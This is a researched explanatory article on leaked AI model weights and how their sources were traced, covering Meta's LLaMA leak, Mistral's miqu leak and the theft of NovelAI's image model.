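# Leaked AI model weights and how their sources were traced

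## What a weight leak is and what it means to trace one

A trained large AI model consists mostly of billions of numbers, which developers call weights. During training, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly makes slight adjustments to the weights until the model predicts text well. The weights contain what the model has learned, and they are stored in one or more ordinary files that a person can copy.

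A weight leak happens when a model's weights reach people the developer did not authorise to have them, whether or not those people then post the file publicly. Nearly everything outsiders know about leaks comes from files that somebody posted. Tracing a leak means working out where the file came from and who let it out.

Two cases come up in most discussions of leaked weights: Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and an early model from the French company Mistral, which appeared in January 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites both when it says that "one of the most capable models of its time" has leaked at least once and arguably twice. Both models were strong for their date, but neither was the most capable at the time. OpenAI released GPT-4, a clearly stronger model than LLaMA, in the same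 month that LLaMA leaked, and had been working with it internally before that. The headline that the RAND report cites for the Mistral model describes it as "nearing GPT-4 performance", which put it somewhat behind a model that had been on sale for ten months.

### Why the file is enough

Training is the expensive part of making a model, and whoever has the weights can skip it. The RAND report gives estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Its estimate for running a trained model is under $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and three words are about four tokens). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

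The weights file alone is not quite enough to run a model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists what else is needed in its definition of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download: the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens; a full account of the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights; and enough code to run the model on any input. These are small next to the weights, and for many models they are already public. The architecture is also hard to keep secret, because many engineers need to know it and one of them could memorize it and take it elsewhere. Nevo and colleagues think an outsider might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. A developer that has lost its weights would therefore be unwise to count on the missing pieces for protection.

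When someone uses a model through the developer's website, the developer can log their requests, refuse them or close the account, but it receives nothing from someone who runs the weights at home. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated", which means that someone has removed a model's tendency to refuse.

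### Why nobody can recall a posted copy

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that once developers deliberately release a model's weights for download, there is no way to withdraw all the copies or make sure they all receive safety updates. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a central point through which the developer could observe how people use the model or pass it on. The same applies to leaked weights, because a copy works without contacting the developer, whether or not its holder had permission to obtain it.

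Developers can still ask websites to take copies down, though a leak of source code rather than weights shows the limits of doing so. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), users had mirrored the code across GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, within hours. By the next morning Anthropic had used a copyright request to remove over 8,000 copies and adaptations, a figure that PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Claude Code Leak Did Not Expose Customer Data* takes from the Wall Street Journal. The removal was fast, but the number of copies shows how far the code had spread in a day, and the request could only remove copies from a website that acts on such requests, not from private disks.

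### Four terms

Gated release is a middle course between keeping weights secret and publishing them. The developer gives the weights only to applicants or customers it has approved. Each recipient then has a complete working copy, so whether the model stays private depends on every recipient's honesty and computer security.

People who pass models around often shrink them first by quantising them, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 gigabytes at 4. Quantising usually makes the output a little worse, but the model is still recognisably the same, even though the file is completely different.

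A file hash is a short string that a standard formula produces from a file's contents. Identical files always give the same hash, while changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, so people can check whether they hold the same file by comparing hashes. A match is very strong evidence that two files are identical, but a mismatch does little to show that the weights came from different sources, because anyone can change the hash by quantising the file or editing one number in it.

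A torrent is a way to distribute large files without a central server. Each person who downloads the file fetches pieces from others who have them, checks the pieces against hashes, and passes them on. The file stays available as long as the people online hold all of its pieces between them, even if the person who first shared it has disconnected.

### Other events that people call leaks

Headlines about an AI "leak" are often about something other than weights. What leaked determines how much harm is possible and what there is to trace.

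Exposed documents and source code are the most common case. In 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's content management system made nearly 3,000 internal files public, including draft announcements of an unreleased model. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), sounds as if the model itself had leaked, but the drafts only revealed that it existed and gave readers no way to use it. Days later, the Claude Code accident exposed a working product's code, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files according to Fortune (2026), but not the model weights, as NDTV noted. Claude Code sends its requests to a model on a company's servers, so the code is not useful without the model.

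People can also use a model without permission while its weights stay where they are. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 members of a private online forum were using Claude Mythos without permission, but it described use of the model, not possession of its weights. Such an intrusion can be serious, but the developer can end it by closing the route in, and until then the intruders' requests pass through computers that keep logs.

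Imitation is harder to classify. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Nevo and colleagues include distillation in their list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights, which makes sense because they are asking how a developer might lose the value of its investment, and a good enough imitation causes such a loss. For tracing, it makes more sense to keep imitation separate, because the imitator trains new weights without taking the original file, so there is no leaked copy to match with a recipient.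 Anthropic also relied on evidence from traffic on its own systems (internet addresses, payment methods, the timing and wording of requests), which a developer doesn't have when its weights are running on somebody else's machine.

Sharing an open-weight model is not a weight leak either, since the developer has already made it available to everyone. According to the RAND report, guarding particular copies no longer has any value after a public release.

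### The four questions

Someone who finds a model file online and wants to know how it got there has four things to establish:

1. Which model is it?
2. Whose copy was it?
3. Which account posted it?
4. Which person did it?

The question "who leaked it?" combines these separate questions, and a good answer to one doesn't necessarily answer the others. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a company gives a model called Heron to forty approved laboratories and hides a slightly different pattern in the weights of each copy. A month later, an account named quietfox posts a model file on a forum. The file is a quantised copy, so its hash matches nothing in the company's records. But when engineers compare its weights with Heron's, they match far too closely for coincidence. The company now knows that Heron has leaked, but not which of the forty laboratories' copies this is.

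Suppose the hidden pattern has survived the shrinking and matches the copy that went to one university group. Eleven people in that group can read the disk that holds the file, and so can anyone who has stolen one of their passwords. Nothing yet connects any of them with quietfox, the account that made the leak public. Quietfox may have no connection to the university and may have picked up the file in a private chat after it had already changed hands twice.

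Now suppose the forum hands over the account's registration details, and the email address belongs to a doctoral student in the group. This is strong evidence, and the first against a particular person, but it only connects the account to the student's email address. The student may have left the email open on a shared office computer, or someone may have stolen the password. Investigators still have to find out who was using the account.

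The questions run from the file to the person, not in the order the evidence turns up. In this story the account name was visible from the first minute, before the company had established anything else. Recognising the model and the copy takes knowledge of AI, or at least of how the developer prepared its files. Identifying the account and the person is ordinary investigation, with server logs, registration records and interviews, and would be much the same if the stolen file were a film. A mistake in an early answer also affects the later ones. If the engineers misread the hidden pattern, eleven innocent people come under suspicion, and better detective work inside that university will not correct the mistake.

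### What a developer knows and what it says

Tracing a leak is separate from public attribution, which is a statement by the developer or an authority about who was responsible. This makes cases harder to follow from outside, because a developer may trace a leak completely and announce nothing, or accuse someone on evidence that nobody else can examine.

Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns shows the gap between what a company says it has traced and what it publishes. Anthropic named the three laboratories and declared "high confidence" in each attribution. It also wrote that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that request data in the Moonshot case matched the public profiles of senior staff, but it named none of these people. It listed the kinds of data it used without releasing the data, so readers have to decide how far to trust its interpretation.

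Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after an internal investigation. The company suspected them of passing information about its models' internal designs, not their weights, to an outside researcher, and said they had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information". The researchers, whose names are public, dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what information they had supposedly mishandled. Outsiders therefore know whom OpenAI held responsible but have almost no way to judge whether it was right.

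A developer may say little about a leak because a wrong public accusation could lead to a lawsuit, and a correct one may show the next leaker which hidden pattern to remove. The culprit may also be a customer the developer wants to keep, or an employee it would rather deal with privately. Silence after a leak is therefore weak evidence about whether the tracing succeeded or failed, and in several of the known cases the public record does not settle the question.

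## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA also included, apparently by mistake, a link that Meta had sent to an approved applicant. The link should have made the leak easy to trace, and perhaps it did, but Meta doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it found the person responsible.

### How Meta gave out the model

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, dated 24 February 2023, announced a language model for researchers who lacked the computing equipment to train their own. It came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta had promised to consider applications for access case by case from academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories, and that the licence ruled out commercial use.

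Researchers applied for access to Meta's *LLaMA* by filling in a Google form. According to the instructions in the model's code repository, an approved applicant received an e-mail containing a "signed URL", pasted it into a short script called download.sh, and ran the script to fetch the files. A signed URL is a web address that includes a code generated by the owner of the server. Such a server normally gives the files to anyone who has a valid address, without asking for a password, so a researcher could have shared the model by forwarding the e-mail.

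### From 4chan to the takedown notices

The sources disagree about the day of the leak. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday 2 March. A user called "llamanon" posted a torrent in a thread about AI chatbots on 4chan, a message board where most people post anonymously. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both give Friday 3 March, without a time. Time zones can't explain the difference, since 9:45 p.m. in India was 11:15 a.m. on Thursday in New York. Perhaps the two outlets dated the leak from when the link spread beyond 4chan. The report that gives a time is the better guide, so the leak happened on 2 March, six days after the announcement.

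Someone then advertised the torrent on Meta's GitHub page in a pull request, a change to a project's files that outsiders can propose and the owners can accept or ignore. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", put the torrent link beside Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the application process. Another pull request offered a torrent of a different set of weights. Neither the magazine nor CyberScoop names who submitted the requests, and there is no particular reason to think llamanon did.

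On 4 March, llamanon's *LLaMA INT8 Inference guide* explained to other 4chan users how to run the model with 8 bits per weight. By the following evening, the guide also linked to versions of the weights that another anonymous user had converted.

On Monday 6 March, Meta said in a statement that it would go on sharing models with approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. Meta conceded only that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". Reuters could not verify the leak independently, and Vice, which received a longer version of the statement, noted that Meta did not deny it. Meta refused to answer when The Verge asked whether the leaked model was authentic and where it had come from. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, had already compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed, and he told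 The Verge that they matched.

Meanwhile Meta was asking websites to take copies down. Vice reported an early request that became public when Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, posted what Vice describes as a notice from GitHub about one user's copy of the model. The best-documented request is *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), which OpSec Online sent to GitHub on Meta's behalf on 20 March, eighteen days after the leak. It targeted llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights. Other users had copied this repository so many times that GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories.

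Meta asked GitHub to remove the material and to take "appropriate actions" against the account holder, a man who had signed the page with his full name. It did not ask GitHub to identify anyone. The notice was therefore an attempt to slow the spread of the model and does not help establish who first released it. The notice could slow the spread only to a limited extent, because llama-dl was a download script and the weights were stored elsewhere.

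### The link in the torrent

The man was Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher whose GitHub username is shawwn. Most of what outsiders know about the leaker's link comes from him. He gave his account in the description of his repository, *llama-dl*, and again in an interview with The Verge on 6 March, transcribed in shawwn (2023).

Presser had started to download the torrent, which his computer estimated would take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a download script containing a link to Meta's servers. He tried the link and it worked. Presser concluded that Meta had sent the link to the person who leaked the model, and that the leaker had included it by accident.

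The link was also much faster than the torrent. The full set of files was about 235 gigabytes, more than half of it the largest model. Presser timed one download from Meta's servers at just over 19 minutes. The same files would have taken about six hours by torrent at around 11 megabytes a second. On the night of Saturday 4 March, he published a script on GitHub that used the leaker's link and announced it on Twitter.

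Presser said Meta shut off the link within two hours. He then copied the files to a Cloudflare storage service, which did not charge him for other people's downloads, and changed his script to fetch them from there. A full download from this mirror took 5,892 seconds, an average of 40 megabytes a second. That was about a fifth of the speed of his timed download from Meta, but more than three times as fast as the torrent. He told The Verge that he assumed thousands of people had used the mirror.

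The two hours are probably an underestimate. Twitter encodes the posting time in each tweet's ID, and the ID of Presser's announcement corresponds to 10:34 p.m. US Central time. An archived version of the page by shawwn (2023) has a 2:43 a.m. update reporting that the link was closed, and in the interview Presser placed the closure at around 2 a.m. That makes it about three and a half to four hours. He may have been counting from a later point, or just tired, since he had been at a party and finished the mirror shortly before 4 a.m. He also gave the average speed of the leaker's link as 120 megabytes a second in one place and around 200 in another. None of this casts much doubt on the central claim that the link existed and worked.

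Presser also checked the files his script had downloaded against the torrent's hashes. He opened the torrent in a file-sharing program, which immediately began sharing the files with other users, and he took this to mean that they were identical to those in the torrent. His script was downloading directly from Meta at that point, so the check is strong evidence that the leaked model was genuine, and it does not depend on Di Ferrante's comparison.

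### How far the link identifies the leaker

Meta's download procedure required recipients to paste the link into download.sh before running it, and the script stayed on the disk afterwards with the link inside. Someone packing up a folder of LLaMA files in a hurry could easily include the script by mistake.

The link was probably unique to one person, but this is less certain than most retellings suggest. Presser called it the leaker's "own unique download link", and Analytics India Magazine wrote of a unique identifier code. In its instructions to applicants, Meta referred to the signed URL in the e-mail but didn't say that everyone's was different. Separate links would have been the sensible way to run such a scheme, but a link sent to a whole batch of applicants would narrow the search much less. The magazine also claimed, without citing evidence, that Meta had created the code specifically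 to catch leakers. Signed URLs are more commonly used to stop people who don't have one from downloading the files.

Presser also inferred that Meta could match the link to a name. When The Verge asked whether the company could track down the leaker, he said he thought so. He said someone at Meta "probably" approved each application and generated a link for that applicant, which would have left the company with a list of every link sent. "I'd be shocked if they don't simply go through that list", he said. This is a reasonable guess from an experienced engineer, but Presser didn't work for Meta and was guessing what records it kept.

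If he was right and Meta traced the link to one approved applicant, that person may still not have been the leaker. The applicant might have created and posted the torrent, but the link would look the same if they had forwarded the e-mail, shared the script with colleagues or had either of them stolen. The name might also be false. Someone who applied as another researcher and got past Meta's checks would have received a working link, and Meta's remark about people trying to "circumvent the approval process" fits that at least as well as it fits a leak by a real applicant. It's even possible that the leaker planted somebody else's link on purpose, but they would have had to obtain one first, and carelessness is a much simpler explanation.

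Analytics India Magazine said that the link put llamanon's personal details at risk, which would be true only if llamanon and the applicant were the same person. They may well have been, but llamanon could also have received the whole folder from someone else and posted it without looking inside.

llamanon last edited the guide to running the model on the evening of 5 March, more than thirteen hours after Presser reported that Meta had closed the link. By then Presser had told a large audience on Twitter where the link came from. A person who had just learned that Meta could look up their name might be expected to disappear. Perhaps llamanon hadn't heard, didn't care, or knew that the link was in another person's name. The late edit makes it slightly less certain that the poster and the applicant were one person, but it is weak evidence because anyone can sign a web page "llamanon".

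Some people had speculated that a Meta employee was behind the leak. Presser doubted it, because Meta was sending links to outside researchers and one of those links had appeared in the torrent. His reasoning seems sound but not conclusive, since an employee with internal access to the weights would have needed an applicant's link only as cover.

The link may also have been the only thing that distinguished the leaked copy from everyone else's. The Verge does not explain how Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones. If he used a copy that Meta had issued to a different recipient, and the two were bit-for-bit identical, then Meta had not hidden a different pattern in each recipient's weights. In that case, the only evidence pointing to the applicant was in a small text file shared with the weights, and anyone who passed on just the weights, or a converted version of them,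 left that evidence out.

### Why the link still worked

The surviving times are in three different time zones. Converted to UTC, they run as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March, about 16:15 | llamanon posts the torrent on 4chan |
| 4 March, 17:21 | llamanon publishes the guide to running the model |
| 5 March, 04:34 | Presser announces his script on Twitter |
| 5 March, 08:43 | Presser reports that the link is closed |
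| 5 March, 09:58 | Presser's mirror is ready |
| 5 March, 22:20 | llamanon last edits the guide |

The link thus seems to have been public for about 60 hours before Presser drew attention to it, and to have stopped working within about four hours afterwards. The 60 hours could be a little too high, because Analytics India Magazine describes llamanon's first post as offering only the 7-billion and 65-billion models, whereas Presser's torrent had all four. A torrent's identifier is calculated from its contents, so adding files creates a new torrent. Either the magazine's description is incomplete or llamanon replaced an earlier torrent with the one Presser used. The identifier in llamanon's guide matches the one on Presser's page, so llamanon was certainly distributing that torrent too.

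Probably nobody at Meta had noticed the link until Presser publicised it, since closing it would have been easy and leaving it open let strangers download the model from Meta's own servers at Meta's expense. But someone could have known about the link and left it open. A busy engineer may have thought it could wait until Monday, because the torrent was already spreading and closing the link would not have stopped it. An investigator may have wanted to see who else used it.

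The link may have stopped working without any decision by Meta. In the instructions for Llama 2, the model's successor, Meta warned that download links "expire after 24 hours and a certain amount of downloads". The leaker's link clearly had no 24-hour limit, but it may have had a download limit, which Presser's followers could have reached in an evening. Presser assumed that people at Meta had noticed what he was doing, and the timing fits either explanation. Under the later 24-hour limit, the link would have expired well before he found it, though this leak may not have been the reason Meta introduced that limit.

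How long the link stayed open does not reliably indicate whether Meta knew whose it was. Someone at Meta could have looked up the owner on the Friday and not closed the link, or could have first opened the torrent on the Sunday morning and identified the owner by midday.

### The senators' letter and Meta's silence

Three months later, two US senators questioned Meta about the leak. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the chair and senior opposition member of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 and asked for answers by 15 June. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread widely because it had so few protections. A press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), said the company's vetting and safeguards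 "appear to have been minimal".

Several of Blumenthal and Hawley's nine questions were about who had received the weights and on what terms. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used to vet them, and what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to keep the model from the public. They asked whether Meta had assessed in advance the risk that the weights would reach unauthorised people. They also asked what it had done since to track the model's distribution, requested copies of any takedown notices, and asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of giving them the weights.

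Meta's answers on vetting would have helped in judging the link. A name on its list would be a solid lead if Meta had carefully verified applicants' identities, but might be of very little use if it had approved anyone with a plausible e-mail address. The senators were investigating Meta's conduct, though, and did not ask in any of their nine questions whether it knew who had leaked the model. The company could have answered every question in full without mentioning the leaker.

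No public reply to the letter is known. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but told employees at a company meeting that week that Meta remained committed to open science in AI. A week after the letter, VentureBeat covered reports that Meta planned to make LLaMA available for commercial use. That month, according to The Decoder, Zuckerberg defended open release inside the company and in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

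Meta is not known to have said that it identified the leaker, and there is no known lawsuit or prosecution over the leak. A case may exist that no reporter noticed, particularly if the plaintiff didn't name the defendant or the parties settled early.

Meta may have found out who leaked the model. It had what looks like one applicant's link and presumably some record of sending it. It also had a reason not to accuse anyone publicly. Its statement of 6 March defended sharing models with researchers, and naming a researcher who had abused that practice would have made the defence harder. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak was likely to reduce trust between companies like Meta and the academics they share their work with.

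## The Mistral leak of January 2024

Ten months after the LLaMA leak, someone posted one of Mistral's models. The company's chief executive confirmed the leak about three days later and blamed a customer's employee, which is much more than Meta is known to have said about LLaMA. Outsiders have little evidence of the source beyond that statement, whereas in the LLaMA case they could examine the leaker's download link.

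### From the upload to the confirmation

VentureBeat reported that an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face on or about 28 January 2024. The model had 70 billion weights, and Miqu Dev provided three quantised copies, nominally at 5, 4 and 2 bits per weight. All three were in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

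Miqu Dev's description in Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* is only 491 bytes long. In it, Miqu Dev called the model the "first model in the potential series" and gave a prompt format and a few settings, but no author, origin or licence.

The same day, an anonymous user, possibly Miqu Dev, posted a link to the files on 4chan. Interest grew as people tested the model. On 30 January, an X user called N8 Programs announced that the model had scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence (post reproduced in TechBriefly, 2024). Only GPT-4 had scored higher.

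Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on X on Wednesday 31 January. TechBriefly's copy of his post has that date, and Slashdot reposted VentureBeat's story about it the same day. The post's ID corresponds to 16:56 UTC, or 17:56 in Paris. The hour of the upload is not known, but the confirmation probably came between three and four days after it.

### How outsiders came to suspect Mistral

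The first clue came from Miqu Dev, who gave the model's prompt format as "Mistral". A prompt format is the set of markers a chat model expects around the user's message, and developers use different ones. The format was weak evidence, because anyone who adapts one of Mistral's openly released models is likely to keep its markers.

The name was another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized", and many others read it the same way. That reading was probably right, but a hoaxer could have chosen the name to suggest Mistral.

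Miqu's answers were better evidence. Customers could use Mistral Medium, Mistral's strongest model at the time, over the internet but could not download it, so anyone could put the same question to it and to miqu. On 30 January an X user called Teortaxes, quoted by Dataconomy (2024), reported that miqu phrased its answers identically to Mistral Medium, even in Russian. Such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a different model trained on Mistral Medium's answers might also have picked up its phrasing.

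Other people looked at how the model was built. A French-speaking user called Nexesenex published tests of it on Hugging Face, in *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat*. Miqu resembled Llama 2 but had an unusual rope base, a setting that affects how a model keeps track of word positions in a long text. Miqu's was 1,000,000, while Llama 2 models normally use 10,000. The only other Llama 2 relative Nexesenex knew of with the higher value was CodeLlama, Meta's model for programmers.

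Nexesenex ruled out the possibility that miqu was CodeLlama by comparing 2-bit copies of the two models on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On passages of 6,144 tokens, miqu scored 3.7 and the 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama scored 153.6, so CodeLlama had more or less broken down at that length. The test didn't point to Mistral in particular.

### The rival explanations

Before Mensch's post, it was plausible that the model was Mistral Medium itself or an earlier version, and that a Mistral employee or a customer had leaked it.

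Mistral might also have released the model on purpose. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* mentions this suspicion and links it to how Mistral had released its previous model, Mixtral. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company tweeted a link to an 87-gigabyte torrent without explanation on 8 December 2023 and did not publish a full account until three days later. An unexplained upload was therefore consistent with its past behaviour. However, Mistral had posted the Mixtral link from its own account, and it had just started selling access to Mistral Medium, so a deliberate release would have given away its best product or something close to it.

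Commenters on Hugging Face offered other explanations. One passed on a claim that the model was a "frankenmerge", a model stitched together from layers of existing ones. Another replied that the claim's source had first called it a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the weights for each token. A third thought it was a mixture of experts trained on Mistral Medium's outputs. Smol AI's *Model*, a digest of developers' conversations, lists three possibilities from the same days: a leak, a distillation of Mistral Medium, or a fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2.

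Distillation was the hardest of these explanations for outsiders to rule out, because it would also explain why the two models sounded alike. A lineage test, which compares models to see whether one derives from another, might have settled the question. But the most direct kind requires the weights of the suspected original, which only Mistral and perhaps some of its customers had.

One commenter came surprisingly close, calling the model "mistral-70b-instruct-alpha01" and guessing that Mistral had trained it on the Llama architecture for a quick presentation to investors. The commenter gave no source for the name, and Mistral is not known to have confirmed it, but it is specific enough that the commenter may not have invented it.

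### What Mensch said

Mensch wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model that Mistral had trained and distributed "quite openly". He said the company had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers. The main part of the training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B.

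This ruled out most rival theories and explained why the model resembled Llama 2. Mistral 7B came out in late September 2023, which made the leaked model about four months old, so a customer could have had it for some time before the upload.

Mensch did not say that the model was Mistral Medium. Smol AI went further in its headline, calling the model "confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a saved stage of a model's training). Mistral Medium may have been developed from the leaked model, or Mistral may have trained both on similar data. The benchmarks suggest that the two models are closely related but don't establish how. N8 Programs placed miqu ahead of Mistral Medium on EQ-Bench, while a post reproduced by Second State placed it just behind on another test.

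Mensch named neither the employee nor the customer, and he didn't say that the employee was Miqu Dev. The employee might have uploaded the files or given them to someone else who did.

He may not have known who the employee was. If Mistral had given this version only to early-access customers, he could have concluded that one of their employees must have leaked it, even if he didn't know which customer was involved. "Over-enthusiastic" sounds like a description of a particular person whose motives he had heard about, but it could also be a tactful way to describe an unknown leaker whose employer was paying Mistral.

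Mensch didn't specify what he meant by "watermarked", and he didn't say that the watermark had helped to identify anyone. He might have meant an ownership mark, which is the same in every copy and would show only that the model was Mistral's, or a recipient mark, which differs from copy to copy and would point to the customer. Mentioning the watermark may also have been useful as a warning to other customers, whether or not it had helped with the tracing.

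### How Mistral could have found the source

If Mistral did know which customer was responsible, most people would first think of a mark identifying the recipient, but the only public evidence for one is Mensch's one word. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, someone asked whether the leaker had escaped the watermark by quantising the model. Another commenter replied that Mistral itself had shared a quantised version with some partners, and that this version was the one that leaked.

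If that reply was correct, the tracing could have been simple. If Mistral put a different mark in each customer's file after quantising it, and Miqu Dev posted one of those files unchanged, Mistral would only have had to compare the file's hash with its records, without extracting any mark. However, the commenter gave no source. Mensch's phrase "a quantised (and watermarked) version" fits the claim, but it would also fit a leaker who had received the full weights and then quantised them.

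The same claim suggests that the file format alone could have shortened the list of suspects, if only some partners had received a quantised file. But Nexesenex thought that Miqu Dev had "most probably" made the 2-bit copy from 16-bit weights, which would mean that Miqu Dev, or whoever supplied the files, had the full model. Another commenter thought Miqu Dev had only the GGUF files. Neither offered proof. The 2-bit and 4-bit copies could also have come from the 5-bit one, since a quantised copy can be quantised again.

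Mistral might not have needed technical evidence if it had given the model to so few customers that it could call them all. Mensch's phrase "a few selected customers" is reasonable evidence of a short list. He also said in an interview in McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn* that Mistral licensed its weights to customers, whose technical teams could modify them at will, so some customers clearly held complete files. But "distributed quite openly" suggests looser control, and Mensch didn't say how many customers had the model.

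The customer may have admitted the leak to Mistral, though there is no direct evidence that it did. This would explain how Mensch could describe the leaker as an employee so soon, and perhaps why he was so gentle about it. A company that recognised its own file on Hugging Face would have had good reason to contact Mistral first.

Mistral seems at least as likely to have identified the source from a short list of possible leakers and a conversation as from a watermark, and it may have used both methods. The case is therefore poor evidence that watermarks can trace a leak in practice, even though Mensch mentioned a watermark and the culprit in the same sentence.

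### Mistral's response and what followed

Mensch opened a pull request titled "Might consider attribution" on the model's Hugging Face page. His account's activity record on the site lists the pull request, so it was not the work of an impostor. The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to have the model removed. Meta, by comparison, had asked websites to take down copies of LLaMA.

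In the Hugging Face thread *Ethical issue(s)*, a user asked the site to take the model down unless Miqu Dev explained where it came from, arguing that leaving it up would discourage companies from sharing models. Several people replied that they would upload it again or were already sharing it by torrent.

They had a point, because copies had already multiplied. A user called 152334H had converted the 5-bit file back to a 16-bit format, which made the model easier to train further but did not restore the lost precision. 152334H published the converted weights on Hugging Face as *miqu-1-70b-sf*, with a licence forbidding people to merge them with other models. One descendant of this version, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, was still available on Hugging Face in August 2026. Its maker had built it by interleaving layers of 152334H's copy, credited Mistral as the source of the original model, and claimed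 that nobody could own the copyright in weights produced by a machine.

Mistral could be relaxed about the leak. The model was old, and Mensch said in the same post that the company had made good progress since. Most commenters praised his handling of the leak, and many asked him to release the original 16-bit weights too. A lawsuit would have annoyed the developers whose goodwill Mistral depended on, and might have exposed a customer.

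No known later report names the leaker or the customer, or mentions a lawsuit or a dismissal. One commenter on the pull request asked Mensch for the name of "that ex-employee", but Mensch had not said or implied that the person had lost their job.

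## Other leaked models and how long tracing took

At least four other models leaked between 2022 and 2024, and none of their developers seems to have named a leaker. Someone stole one of the models in a break-in, and the other three leaked within weeks of their planned public releases.

### NovelAI's image model

NovelAI is a subscription website for writing stories with AI, run by the US company Anlatan. On 3 October 2022 it added an image generator, a custom version of the openly available model Stable Diffusion that drew in the style of Japanese anime. Subscribers typed a description and got back a picture, but they never received the weights. On 6 October, someone broke into the company's systems.

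About a week after the theft, Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage* reported that a 4chan user had extracted the model "using an exploit on GitHub" and that people were sharing it online. The article doesn't explain the exploit. Weights files are usually too large for an ordinary GitHub repository, so the intruder may have found a password or access key there for Anlatan's model storage, but this is a guess.

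Anlatan had not given the model to anyone, so it had no list of recipients to check. The source could have been anyone on its staff or anyone on the internet with the skill to break in. Anlatan would have had to rely on whatever evidence the intruder left in GitHub's logs and its own server logs, none of which is public.

The company's known legal efforts targeted people spreading the files. Anlatan (2022), a takedown notice to GitHub dated 30 November, concerned a repository that linked to the leaked software and contained some of the company's server code. The notice also listed 23 copies of the repository under other accounts. Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code". It did not accuse the user of the break-in, and it entered "N/a" for the alleged infringer's contact details.

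Anlatan may have sent similar notices earlier. An anonymous Hugging Face post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, quotes two requests of 12 November in which the company asked Google to act against notebooks (shared web pages that run code) distributing "leaked checkpoint" files. Other users called the post spam, and its title mentions a $500,000 fine that is not in the quoted requests. The requests are probably genuine, because the post gives their numbers in Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, where a hoax would be easy to expose.

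NovelAI publicly accused one person, a developer known as automatic1111, of stealing code rather than leaking the model. Automatic1111 had written a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion, and NovelAI noticed that it shared some code with NovelAI's own software. Analytics India Magazine called the allegations unfounded, reporting that automatic1111's code was open source and had come out first. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, still distanced itself from automatic1111 and took over the model's communities on Reddit and Discord. Anyone following the dispute casually could easily have concluded that automatic1111 was behind the leak.

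NovelAI put the weights of *nai-anime-v1-full* on Hugging Face for research and personal use in August 2024, judging by its file history. The company described it as "our oldest anime model", so it was probably the stolen model or a closely related one. By then the stolen copy had been circulating for 22 months.

### Three models that leaked shortly before release

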